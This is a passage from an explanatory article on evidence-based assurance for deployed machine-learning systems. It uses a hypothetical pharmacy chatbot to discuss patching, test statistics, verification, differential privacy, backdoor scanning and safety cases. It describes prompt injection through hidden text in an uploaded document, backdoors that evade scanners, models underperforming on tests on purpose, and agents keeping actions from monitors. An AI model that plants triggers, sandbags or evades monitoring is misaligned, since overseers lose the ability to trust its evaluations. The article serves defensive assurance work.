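# Assurance for deployed machine-learning systems: patching, managing and retiring models after release

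## What assurance means for a deployed machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and shops use them to answer customers. Assurance is confidence, based on evidence, that such a system meets its security requirements and does not show certain known failures. The evidence may be a test result, a mathematical certificate or a record of training, and it describes the system at the time it was collected. Organisations later add data, correct faults, replace versions and eventually switch the system off. After each change, somebody has to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

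### Assurance and trust

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on governing machine learning, distinguishes trust from assurance by drawing on Matt Bishop's standard computer security textbook, *Computer Security Art and Science, 2nd Edition* (2018). (Elisabeth Sullivan and Michelle Ruppel contributed the textbook's part on assurance.) The survey describes trust as the often ill-defined belief that a system is secure, and assurance as the set of techniques people use to build confidence, based on evidence, that the system meets its requirements. A customer can trust a chatbot because it writes politely, but its politeness doesn't provide assurance.

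Bishop's lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) define an entity as trustworthy if there is enough credible evidence to believe that it will meet a set of requirements, and trust as a measure of that trustworthiness. The slides use "assurance" sometimes for the confidence and sometimes for the evidence behind it. Using the word only for the confidence is clearer, because evidence can stay the same while the confidence it justifies declines.

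Assurance also depends on who must be confident in the system and where it will be used. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. The same test results might therefore satisfy a shop manager but not a medicines regulator, or justify use in one setting without providing evidence about another.

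Bishop splits assurance into four types. Policy assurance is evidence that the requirements are complete and consistent, design assurance is evidence that the design can meet them, and implementation assurance is evidence that the finished system follows the design. Operational assurance is evidence that the system keeps meeting its requirements through installation, configuration and daily use. Most of the difficulty with deployed machine learning concerns operational assurance. Bishop lists maintenance, faulty upgrades and decommissioning among the sources of security problems, so repairing a system can reduce assurance in it.

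### The 2021 framework, and what training does

Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide their framework into four parts: ownership, accountability, assurance and life-cycle management. Ownership establishes whose model and whose data are in question. Accountability involves tracing failures to those responsible and having auditors look for new ones. Life-cycle management covers patching a system and retiring it. They treat it separately because no amount of assurance before release removes the need for later changes, and because restoring a backup does not help when the backup already contains the fault. By patching, they mean either machine unlearning (changing a model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been part of its training) or fine-tuning.

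Both terms need some account of training. In the supervised learning that the survey takes as its model case, the builder starts with a collection of inputs, each with a correct label. The model is a function from inputs to labels, and its outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A loss function scores how wrong the model is. With the common cross-entropy loss, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label: about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. The training program draws a random batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

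w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on the batch and η sets the step size. The program repeats this update until the loss is acceptably low. A language model produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train it by essentially the same rule, using the next fragment of a text as the label.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data, using the same steps as the original training. According to the survey, owners fine-tune a model when new data keeps arriving or when they want to use it for a related task, such as reading another country's traffic signs. The main hazard the survey describes is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new behaviour gets worse on data it used to handle well.

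Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide a model's life into data collection, data cleaning, training, testing, serving and retirement. Testing uses examples held back from training, and normally assumes that they resemble the data the model will receive in use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that people often leave out retirement, but they spend only one paragraph on how to do it. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats end of life as a full stage, in which the owner decommissions models and data properly and passes on what it has learned.

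### The model, the system around it and the surface

A deployed machine-learning system consists of a model and the components that work with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, uses "AI model" for the learned parameters alone and "AI system" for the model together with its surrounding components, including preprocessing software, sensors, logical rules and hardware. In a present-day assistant, the surrounding components typically include standing instructions, input and output filters, document retrieval, tools that the model can call, and routing that decides which model or person handles a request.

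Users see a product name, a chat window and replies, but not the model's weights or how requests are routed. The system's owner can rewrite the instructions or replace the whole model while the product looks the same. Even the model's name doesn't reliably identify what is running, since it may be an alias whose underlying version the provider can change.

Evidence about one layer does not automatically apply to another. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its components is secure, and that proper controls can make a system secure despite insecure parts. The 2021 survey deals almost entirely with the model, and both of its forms of patching act on the weights. It explicitly excludes the computer systems that support machine learning and assumes they are trustworthy, which is a large assumption for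 a chatbot with access to customers' orders.

### A pharmacy's assistant

A hypothetical pharmacy chain adds a customer-service assistant to its phone app. The chain rents a language model from an outside provider, which has fine-tuned a copy for it on old customer-service conversations. The chain's engineers have added a page of standing instructions, a search over the patient leaflets for the medicines it sells, a tool that looks up and changes orders, a filter on outgoing replies and a route to a human pharmacist. Customers see a chat window with the chain's logo. The chain is the model owner, the organisation that puts the model into service and is responsible for it, even though the weights are stored on the provider's machines.

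The chain's managers want to announce that "the assistant is safe", but no test could confirm or refute that. In Bishop's terms, it is at most a security objective, which is a high-level concern, whereas a security requirement is specific and concrete. One of his definitions of a security policy helps turn the objective into a requirement. It describes a policy as a statement that divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones. For the assistant, the relevant states are replies and tool actions. A usable requirement therefore lets two people look at the same reply and agree whether the chain permits it. "Every dose in a reply matches the current leaflet for that medicine" is usable because anyone with the leaflet can check it.

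Security has a broad meaning here. Chandrasekaran and colleagues sort the risks into integrity (whether outputs are correct), privacy and fairness, and they count both attacks and accidents as causes of failure.

| Concern | Security requirement | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Every dose in a reply matches the current leaflet for that medicine. | For a feverish child, the assistant scales the adult dose by body weight. |
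| Privacy | No reply contains another customer's name, address or prescription. | Given the start of an address from the old conversations, the assistant completes it. |
| Fairness | For the same question, customers get the offer of a pharmacist equally often in every language the app supports. | Replies in Polish leave the offer out. |
| Resistance to attack | Text inside an uploaded document never causes a change to an order. | Hidden text in a prescription scan redirects a delivery. |

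A requirement limits all the system's behaviour, including replies nobody has seen yet. A known failure is a fault that someone has observed or described, specific enough to test for. The chain can ask the assistant about the feverish child in fifty different wordings and count the wrong doses. A count of zero is some evidence that the assistant doesn't have that fault, but weaker evidence that it meets the requirement, because it might still get the leaflet for eye drops wrong.

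There is also no agreed catalogue to copy the list from. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the field still lacks a widely accepted standard for categorising weaknesses, which conventional software has had for years. One starting point is a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. The OECD's policy catalogue describes it as ranging from data poisoning to attacks on AI agents and setting out the limits of each countermeasure. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording a weakness without a general fix as a class, and each concrete way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. The chain would then enter "instructions hidden in documents" as a class and the redirected delivery as one case of it, and would keep the class on the list after fixing that case.

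For some entries, someone must decide what counts as a vulnerability before testing begins. Musser and colleagues found deep uncertainty about this. They give the example of a person wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera, who may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The pharmacy has the same problem with a customer who claims to be a nurse in order to get a dose. The requirement has to specify how to classify such cases, or each tester will decide for themselves.

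### Why a model fault is harder to remove than a bug

Suppose the app's order page shows customers other people's orders because a programmer forgot to check that an order number belongs to the account in use. An engineer finds the faulty code, adds the check and ships the same corrected code to everyone. Patching can still fail, often for organisational reasons. Bishop's slides cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which investigators attributed to the company's failure to install an important patch.

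The wrong dose for a child has no single place in the model where it can be corrected. Musser and colleagues trace most vulnerabilities in models to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which is hard to predict before training is complete. The chain could ask for fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant declines to calculate doses. But the weights that produce the wrong dose also produce the assistant's other replies, so changing them may make it refuse to quote the leaflet's dose for adults. The assistant may also still calculate a child's dose when the customer phrases the question as a school exercise.

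Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, set out this comparison with ordinary software in a March 2022 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They named four differences, and allowed that each has exceptions:

- Patches are harder to make. They often close the hole only in part, at a high price in money or performance.
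- Many systems will therefore stay in service with vulnerabilities that the vendor knows about and cannot or will not fix.
- Vulnerabilities can be specific to one user's copy, since owners adapt models to their own data. A fix for the common base model may not suit every copy.
- Published attacks are less useful to real attackers than they look, because they tend to be brittle and to work mainly under laboratory conditions.

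Their figures for the first point come from image classifiers, which small, deliberately chosen noise patterns can fool. The winning entry in a competition to cure this weakness needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. The noise still fooled it more than half the time. Their other case is GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. OpenAI noticed a bug in its training data and left it there, judging it not serious enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million for retraining. (Fine-tuning, which the 2021 survey counts as a patch, costs far less than a full retraining, so the bill for GPT-3 is an upper bound on what a repair must cost.)

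A defence against one kind of attack can also weaken a model in other ways. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier for them to get the model to detect a tank that isn't there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it leak more of its private training data. In a presentation, Apostol Vassilev of NIST states the general rule that nobody can maximise accuracy and robustness to attack at the same time, so organisations have to choose.

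Lohn and Hoffman therefore advised putting mitigations ahead of patches for machine learning, the reverse of disclosure rules for ordinary software, which treat measures other than a patch as stopgaps. They also wanted warnings to go to the users who bear the risk as well as to the vendor. A mitigation lowers the likelihood or harm of a failure while leaving the underlying fault in place. Whether a change counts as a mitigation depends on whether one is assessing the model or the whole deployed system. If the pharmacy's filter deletes every dose that does not match the leaflet, the model's fault remains, but the deployed system may now meet its requirement. The chain may then make a claim about the assistant's replies, though not about the model, and only while the filter stays in place.

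Later work mostly supports the advice on patching. Musser and colleagues repeated the argument in 2023 and expected more mitigation and less outright removal of faults, but Lohn helped to organise their workshop, so this is hardly an independent check. Sinha and colleagues, writing from Carnegie Mellon in 2025, still called many weaknesses "unpatchable" and saw little progress on manipulated images after more than a decade of research. They also played down the contrast with ordinary computing, which has lasting flaws too, such as the Spectre weakness in processors, that the industry manages by blocking known attacks and layering defences. The difference seems to be more in how often such flaws occur than in their kind. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, still treats whether models can be "patched" at all as an open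 question, and reports that 36 percent of the vendors had no channel for reporting a vulnerability.

The strongest support concerns language models, on which the 2022 brief offered little. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares two attacks that look alike. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries remove the underlying flaw by keeping commands and data apart. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text that a language model will read, like the hidden line in the prescription scan. A language model has no separate channel for commands, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C concludes that the flaw may never be fully removed and recommends fixed, conventional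 safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces.

Prompt injection also counts against Lohn and Hoffman's fourth difference. An attacker can hide a sentence in a document without the favourable lighting and camera angles that made attacks on image classifiers so fragile, and David C writes that prompt injection is regularly reported. He expects attackers to need several attempts, which gives an owner who keeps logs a chance to notice them. Still, the pharmacy chain would be unwise to rely on attackers' clumsiness for any part of its assurance. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool. For the chain, that could mean not using the model for doses at all and having ordinary software display the leaflet.

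## Tests, proofs and training guarantees before release

Suppose the pharmacy chain keeps the language model and needs evidence, before launch, that every dose in a reply matches the leaflet. The simplest approach is to ask the assistant questions and count the wrong doses. Mathematical proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only for much smaller networks. One kind of training guarantees limits on what the finished model can reveal. These methods are little use against behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the weights, so the chain would need to search for that separately.

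### What a clean test run shows

Let p be the probability that the assistant gives a wrong dose in reply to a randomly chosen customer question. The chain's engineers draw n questions at random from old conversations and check each reply against the leaflet. If the questions are independent, the chance that all n replies are right is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent upper bound, the engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

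(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If customers send a million dosing requests a day, the tests therefore don't rule out about 1,000 wrong doses a day. Lowering the bound to one wrong dose a day would take three million tests without a failure.

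The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were 0.1 percent or more, at most one in twenty runs of 3,000 tests would produce no failures. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would weaken the bound only slightly, from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent, and would give the engineers a known failure to work on.

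The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask. Fifty correct answers about the feverish child give an upper bound of 6 percent on the error rate, but only for questions worded like those fifty. If the assistant gets them all right for one shared reason, such as a standing instruction that mentions fever, the fifty tests may provide little more evidence than one.

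The bound also depends on the checker. If the checker detects only half of the wrong doses, a run with no detected errors bounds p/2 rather than p, so the upper bound on p doubles to 6/n.

None of this applies when an attacker chooses the inputs, because p is an average over ordinary questions. If one request in ten million makes the assistant redirect a delivery, three thousand random tests have a 0.03 percent chance of including such a request. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time, making the failure rate 100 percent. Owners therefore also pay people to hunt for failures, which is called red-teaming. It's a good way to find faults, but a hunt that finds none gives no bound like 3/n, because the testers' ideas aren't a random sample of what an attacker might try.

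### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Few owners can check three million replies by hand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each question came to producing a failure. (Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the models they tested.)

A language model chooses each fragment of text partly by chance, so a question that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the ten-thousandth. The team calls the chance of a harmful answer to a given question its elicitation probability. Engineers can estimate it by asking the question many times. If the harmful answer is one exact sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to successive fragments, even if the sentence is too unlikely to turn up in a test.

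In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a · ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that only one question in n reaches, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies this by predicting a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

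An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow as more questions are asked. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, one question in 10,000 reaches 10⁻² and one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. A test that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly find no harmful answers, yet 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets the harmful answer one time in ten.

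To check the method, the team had a language model write questions asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 questions and compared them with the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time across all settings, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. Underestimates of the risk, the dangerous kind of mistake for an owner deciding on a release, occurred in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

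Most of these experiments tracked one exact harmful sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would get an answer containing the keyword more often than not.

Small probabilities also add up when no single request is especially risky. If each of n requests has its own elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million requests with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is 63 percent.

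The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. If the pharmacy tested 1,000 questions and then answered a million on its first day, it would already be at that limit. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend further, but they haven't checked. They also assumed that the mix of questions stays the same and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore compensates for the small size of a test, but it handles attackers no better than the rule of three does.

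### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs instead of a sample. The user supplies the network with its exact weights, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier returns either a proof that every input in the set satisfies the condition or a counterexample that violates it, but it often runs out of time and returns neither.

Most verifiers work out the range of values each number inside the network can take. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this layer by layer up to the outputs. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change to the image can alter the answer.

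Simple ranges soon become too wide. If a later neuron subtracts that result from itself, the answer is always zero, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Better tools therefore track how each value depends on the inputs. When that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs zero for negative values and passes positive ones through, so the verifier can check the negative and positive cases separately. If the inputs to k neurons could be either negative or positive, there may be 2^k cases, which is why verification gets slow.

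In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of a yearly contest for neural-network verifiers. The organisers ran 13 verifiers on machines of similar cost. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network. The table gives the winner's results on five of the contest's benchmarks.

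| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

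A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 properties unsettled. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers, because each of their properties had a limit of 100 seconds, against an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16, and the people who proposed the benchmark had removed the easy cases. But they had also cut the transformers down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Language models have billions of parameters, so the chain has no realistic prospect of verifying its assistant this way.

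Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most properties with counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal when a tool reports proofs it hasn't found. Act also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, although the organisers deducted 150 points for each such mistake and awarded only 10 for a correct result. The winner made one such mistake and the fourth-placed tool made 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, made none. That result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the tool is correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

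A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while computers round numbers. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary can become valid or invalid depending on how the software runs the network. If the owner later stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, this changes the network, so the old proof no longer applies.

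A proof is most useful when people can state the requirement directly in terms of the inputs. The aircraft networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can say which advice is acceptable for which range of them. Requirements for text are harder to state this way. In the sentence benchmark, which covers medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proposers generated rephrasings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their points and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The winner reached an answer for all 1,080 boxes, and 662 of them contained a point with the wrong label.

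The pharmacy could put a classifier like this in front of the assistant to send medical questions to a pharmacist. A proof would show that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in a box, but a customer's new wording might fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

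Image classifiers have a similar problem with new inputs, because each proof covers only small changes to one test picture. One classifier in the competition, which its builder had trained to make verification easier, labelled 83.5 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. When every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, a verifier could confirm the right label for only 66.0 percent of the pictures. A classifier of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the verifier could confirm the right label under those changes for 35.5 percent. A new picture needs its own proof, so the 66 percent is only an estimate, from a sample, of the share of new pictures that could be verified.

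### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a route that doesn't require analysing the network's interior. Start with any classifier f. To label an image x, make many copies of it, add random noise to each one and let f vote. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

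The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and pB the share that get the runner-up. The label of g then cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps with the old one, so the winner's share of the votes can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting these two bounds equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

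With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The owner estimates pA from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out. By the rule of three, if 300 copies all get the same label, the owner can say with 95 percent confidence that pA is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16. A million unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 2.3. More noise also increases R, but it makes the image harder for f to recognise.

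A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x. Cohen and colleagues measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of images. If each image has 150,528 colour values, as in the VGGNet16 benchmark, and an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over them, each value moves by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. An attacker could also change a single value by half its range.

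Within the ball, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the weights, which random testing cannot ensure. But few changes that people care about fit inside a small ball. Moving a camera slightly to the left greatly alters thousands of colour values, though the scene stays the same. With text, a tiny edit can also change the correct answer, as when replacing "adult" with "child" changes the correct dose, while a complete rewording may leave the answer the same.

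*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, and it also notes a line of negative results about the method. These extensions are of little help if nobody can specify numerically which inputs should get the same answer.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier f. If an owner certifies g but serves f because hundreds of runs per image take too much compute, the certificate does not cover the model customers use. Smoothing can certify a label that is stable but wrong, as when f classifies nearly every noisy copy of a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

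### Differential privacy

The pharmacy's privacy requirement needs a different kind of evidence. Language models can memorise rare items in their training data, such as credit card numbers, and complete them later. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier work that compared several remedies and found that only differentially private training was effective, though it often made the model perform worse.

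The definition compares two training runs. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

δ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually far below one divided by the number of records. ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If δ is zero, including a customer's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8.

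Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain customer's record was in the training data, and then studies the model. With ε = 1 the attacker's confidence can rise to at most 73 percent. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, which is hardly a limit at all. A provider who advertises differentially private training without stating ε has therefore claimed almost nothing. (A large ε doesn't show that the model leaks, only that the guarantee no longer excludes it.)

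To achieve this, developers change the training step described earlier. They calculate each record's adjustment separately, shrink any that exceed a set size and add random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single customer from changing the weights much, and the noise hides most of the effect that remains. Every step adds to the privacy loss, so the training software keeps a running total. The noise also obscures useful rare patterns, which explains much of the loss in performance.

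The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If the provider counts each conversation as one record with ε = 0.5, a customer with 20 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 10, so the chain should ask for each customer to count as one record. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover an address that also appears in a relative's conversations, or the data used to train the original model. The assistant's order tool can also fetch an address straight from the database. The chain can claim that the weights reveal little about any one customer's conversations, but this is weaker than its requirement that no reply contains another customer's address.

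Nobody can confirm the guarantee by inspecting the finished weights, since a run without noise could in principle have produced the same ones. The evidence is a record of how training was done, so the pharmacy has to rely on the provider's logs and code. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue more generally that assurance research should pay more attention to the training algorithm, and that owners should collect evidence during training instead of examining the model afterwards.

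In return, the guarantee survives any later change to the model that doesn't use the protected records again, including compression and fine-tuning on other data. Fine-tuning on the same conversations a second time adds to the total ε. A count of wrong doses may no longer be accurate after any change to the weights, because the change can alter the replies.

### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If no customer types the phrase, the chain's 3,000 random tests won't reveal the backdoor. The resulting bound will be correct for ordinary customers, but it won't help against someone who knows the trigger.

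Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for language models whose weights are available. The scanner makes the suspect model generate text without a prompt, on the assumption that a model which has learned a trigger may also have memorised it and may reproduce it. This works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

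These are good figures, but the trial was small. Thirteen results without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in five, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The scanner missed 12 percent of the poisoned models, so if the trial is representative, a scan that finds nothing reduces the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about eight. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

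The assumption about memorised triggers is weaker when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner, but it suggests that searching for suspicious phrases could easily miss such a backdoor.

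Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a harmless trigger switches the reply from English to French or German. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, and an owner inspecting a rented model would not. They also found that the patterns that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so finding a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it.

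Backdoors can also be detected while the model is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ConfGuard* that a backdoored model produces its planted text with unusually high and steady confidence. Their program monitors the probabilities of successive tokens and raises an alarm when they stay suspiciously high, adding almost no delay. This method relies on the model reproducing a particular text, so it would be less likely to detect a backdoor that makes the assistant slightly careless about doses.

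Defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports this pattern for a scanner that reads a model's weights without running the model. The scanner's developers fixed the detection rule before building new triggers to test it, a stricter procedure than usual. On two small language models, the scanner identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Against an attacker who knew how the scanner worked, it succeeded in 0 of 16. If the pharmacy chain's provider reports a clean scan, the chain should ask which kinds of backdoor the scanner has found before and whether anyone has tried to hide one from it.

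## Assurance cases and the changes that invalidate them

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. By launch day, the pharmacy chain might have a count of wrong doses, its provider's training logs, a proof about a small classifier and a clean backdoor scan. The assurance case must set out which requirement each item supports and what would invalidate that evidence. When the chain later changes something, its engineers can use the written argument to find the parts that no longer hold.

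Most of the practice comes from safety engineering, where engineers call the document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), standards and regulations already require them in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It doesn't extend the suggestion to companies that build products on those models, but the pharmacy chain can use the same structure.

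### The parts of a case

A case starts with a top claim, for example that the assistant does not reveal one customer's records to another. The context specifies the system, users and setting that the claim covers. The author splits the claim into sub-claims, and splits those further until a piece of evidence can directly support each one. The author also lists any assumptions the case relies on but does not argue for. Paterson and colleagues draw the case as boxes and arrows in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format with a symbol for claims that still lack support. They stress that the argument holds only while its stated context and assumptions do.

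A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a customer's screenshot of somebody else's address. Others undermine the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, if the chain's testers used new accounts with no orders, their failure to find a leak is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

A less familiar defeater is that a capable model may deliberately underperform on tests of its capabilities. In a set of sketches for future safety cases, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers could not rule this out, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the capability. Monitoring evidence can fail in a similar way. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October 2026 that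 agents inside OpenAI could have used a flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. While such a flaw exists, a lack of alarms doesn't show that the agents behaved well.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for building a safety case while a machine-learning component is still in development. At the end of each stage, the team writes a section of the argument by filling in a reusable template. The last column of the table applies the stages to the pharmacy's small classifier for medical questions.

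| Stage | What the team produces | For the pharmacy's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, and a top claim with its context | Dosing questions go to a pharmacist. |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and results of checking them against stage 1 | At least 99 in 100 dosing questions get the label "medical", in every supported language. |
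| 3. Data management | Data requirements, separate datasets for training and testing, and results of checking the data | Customer questions that pharmacists have labelled, including misspelt ones |
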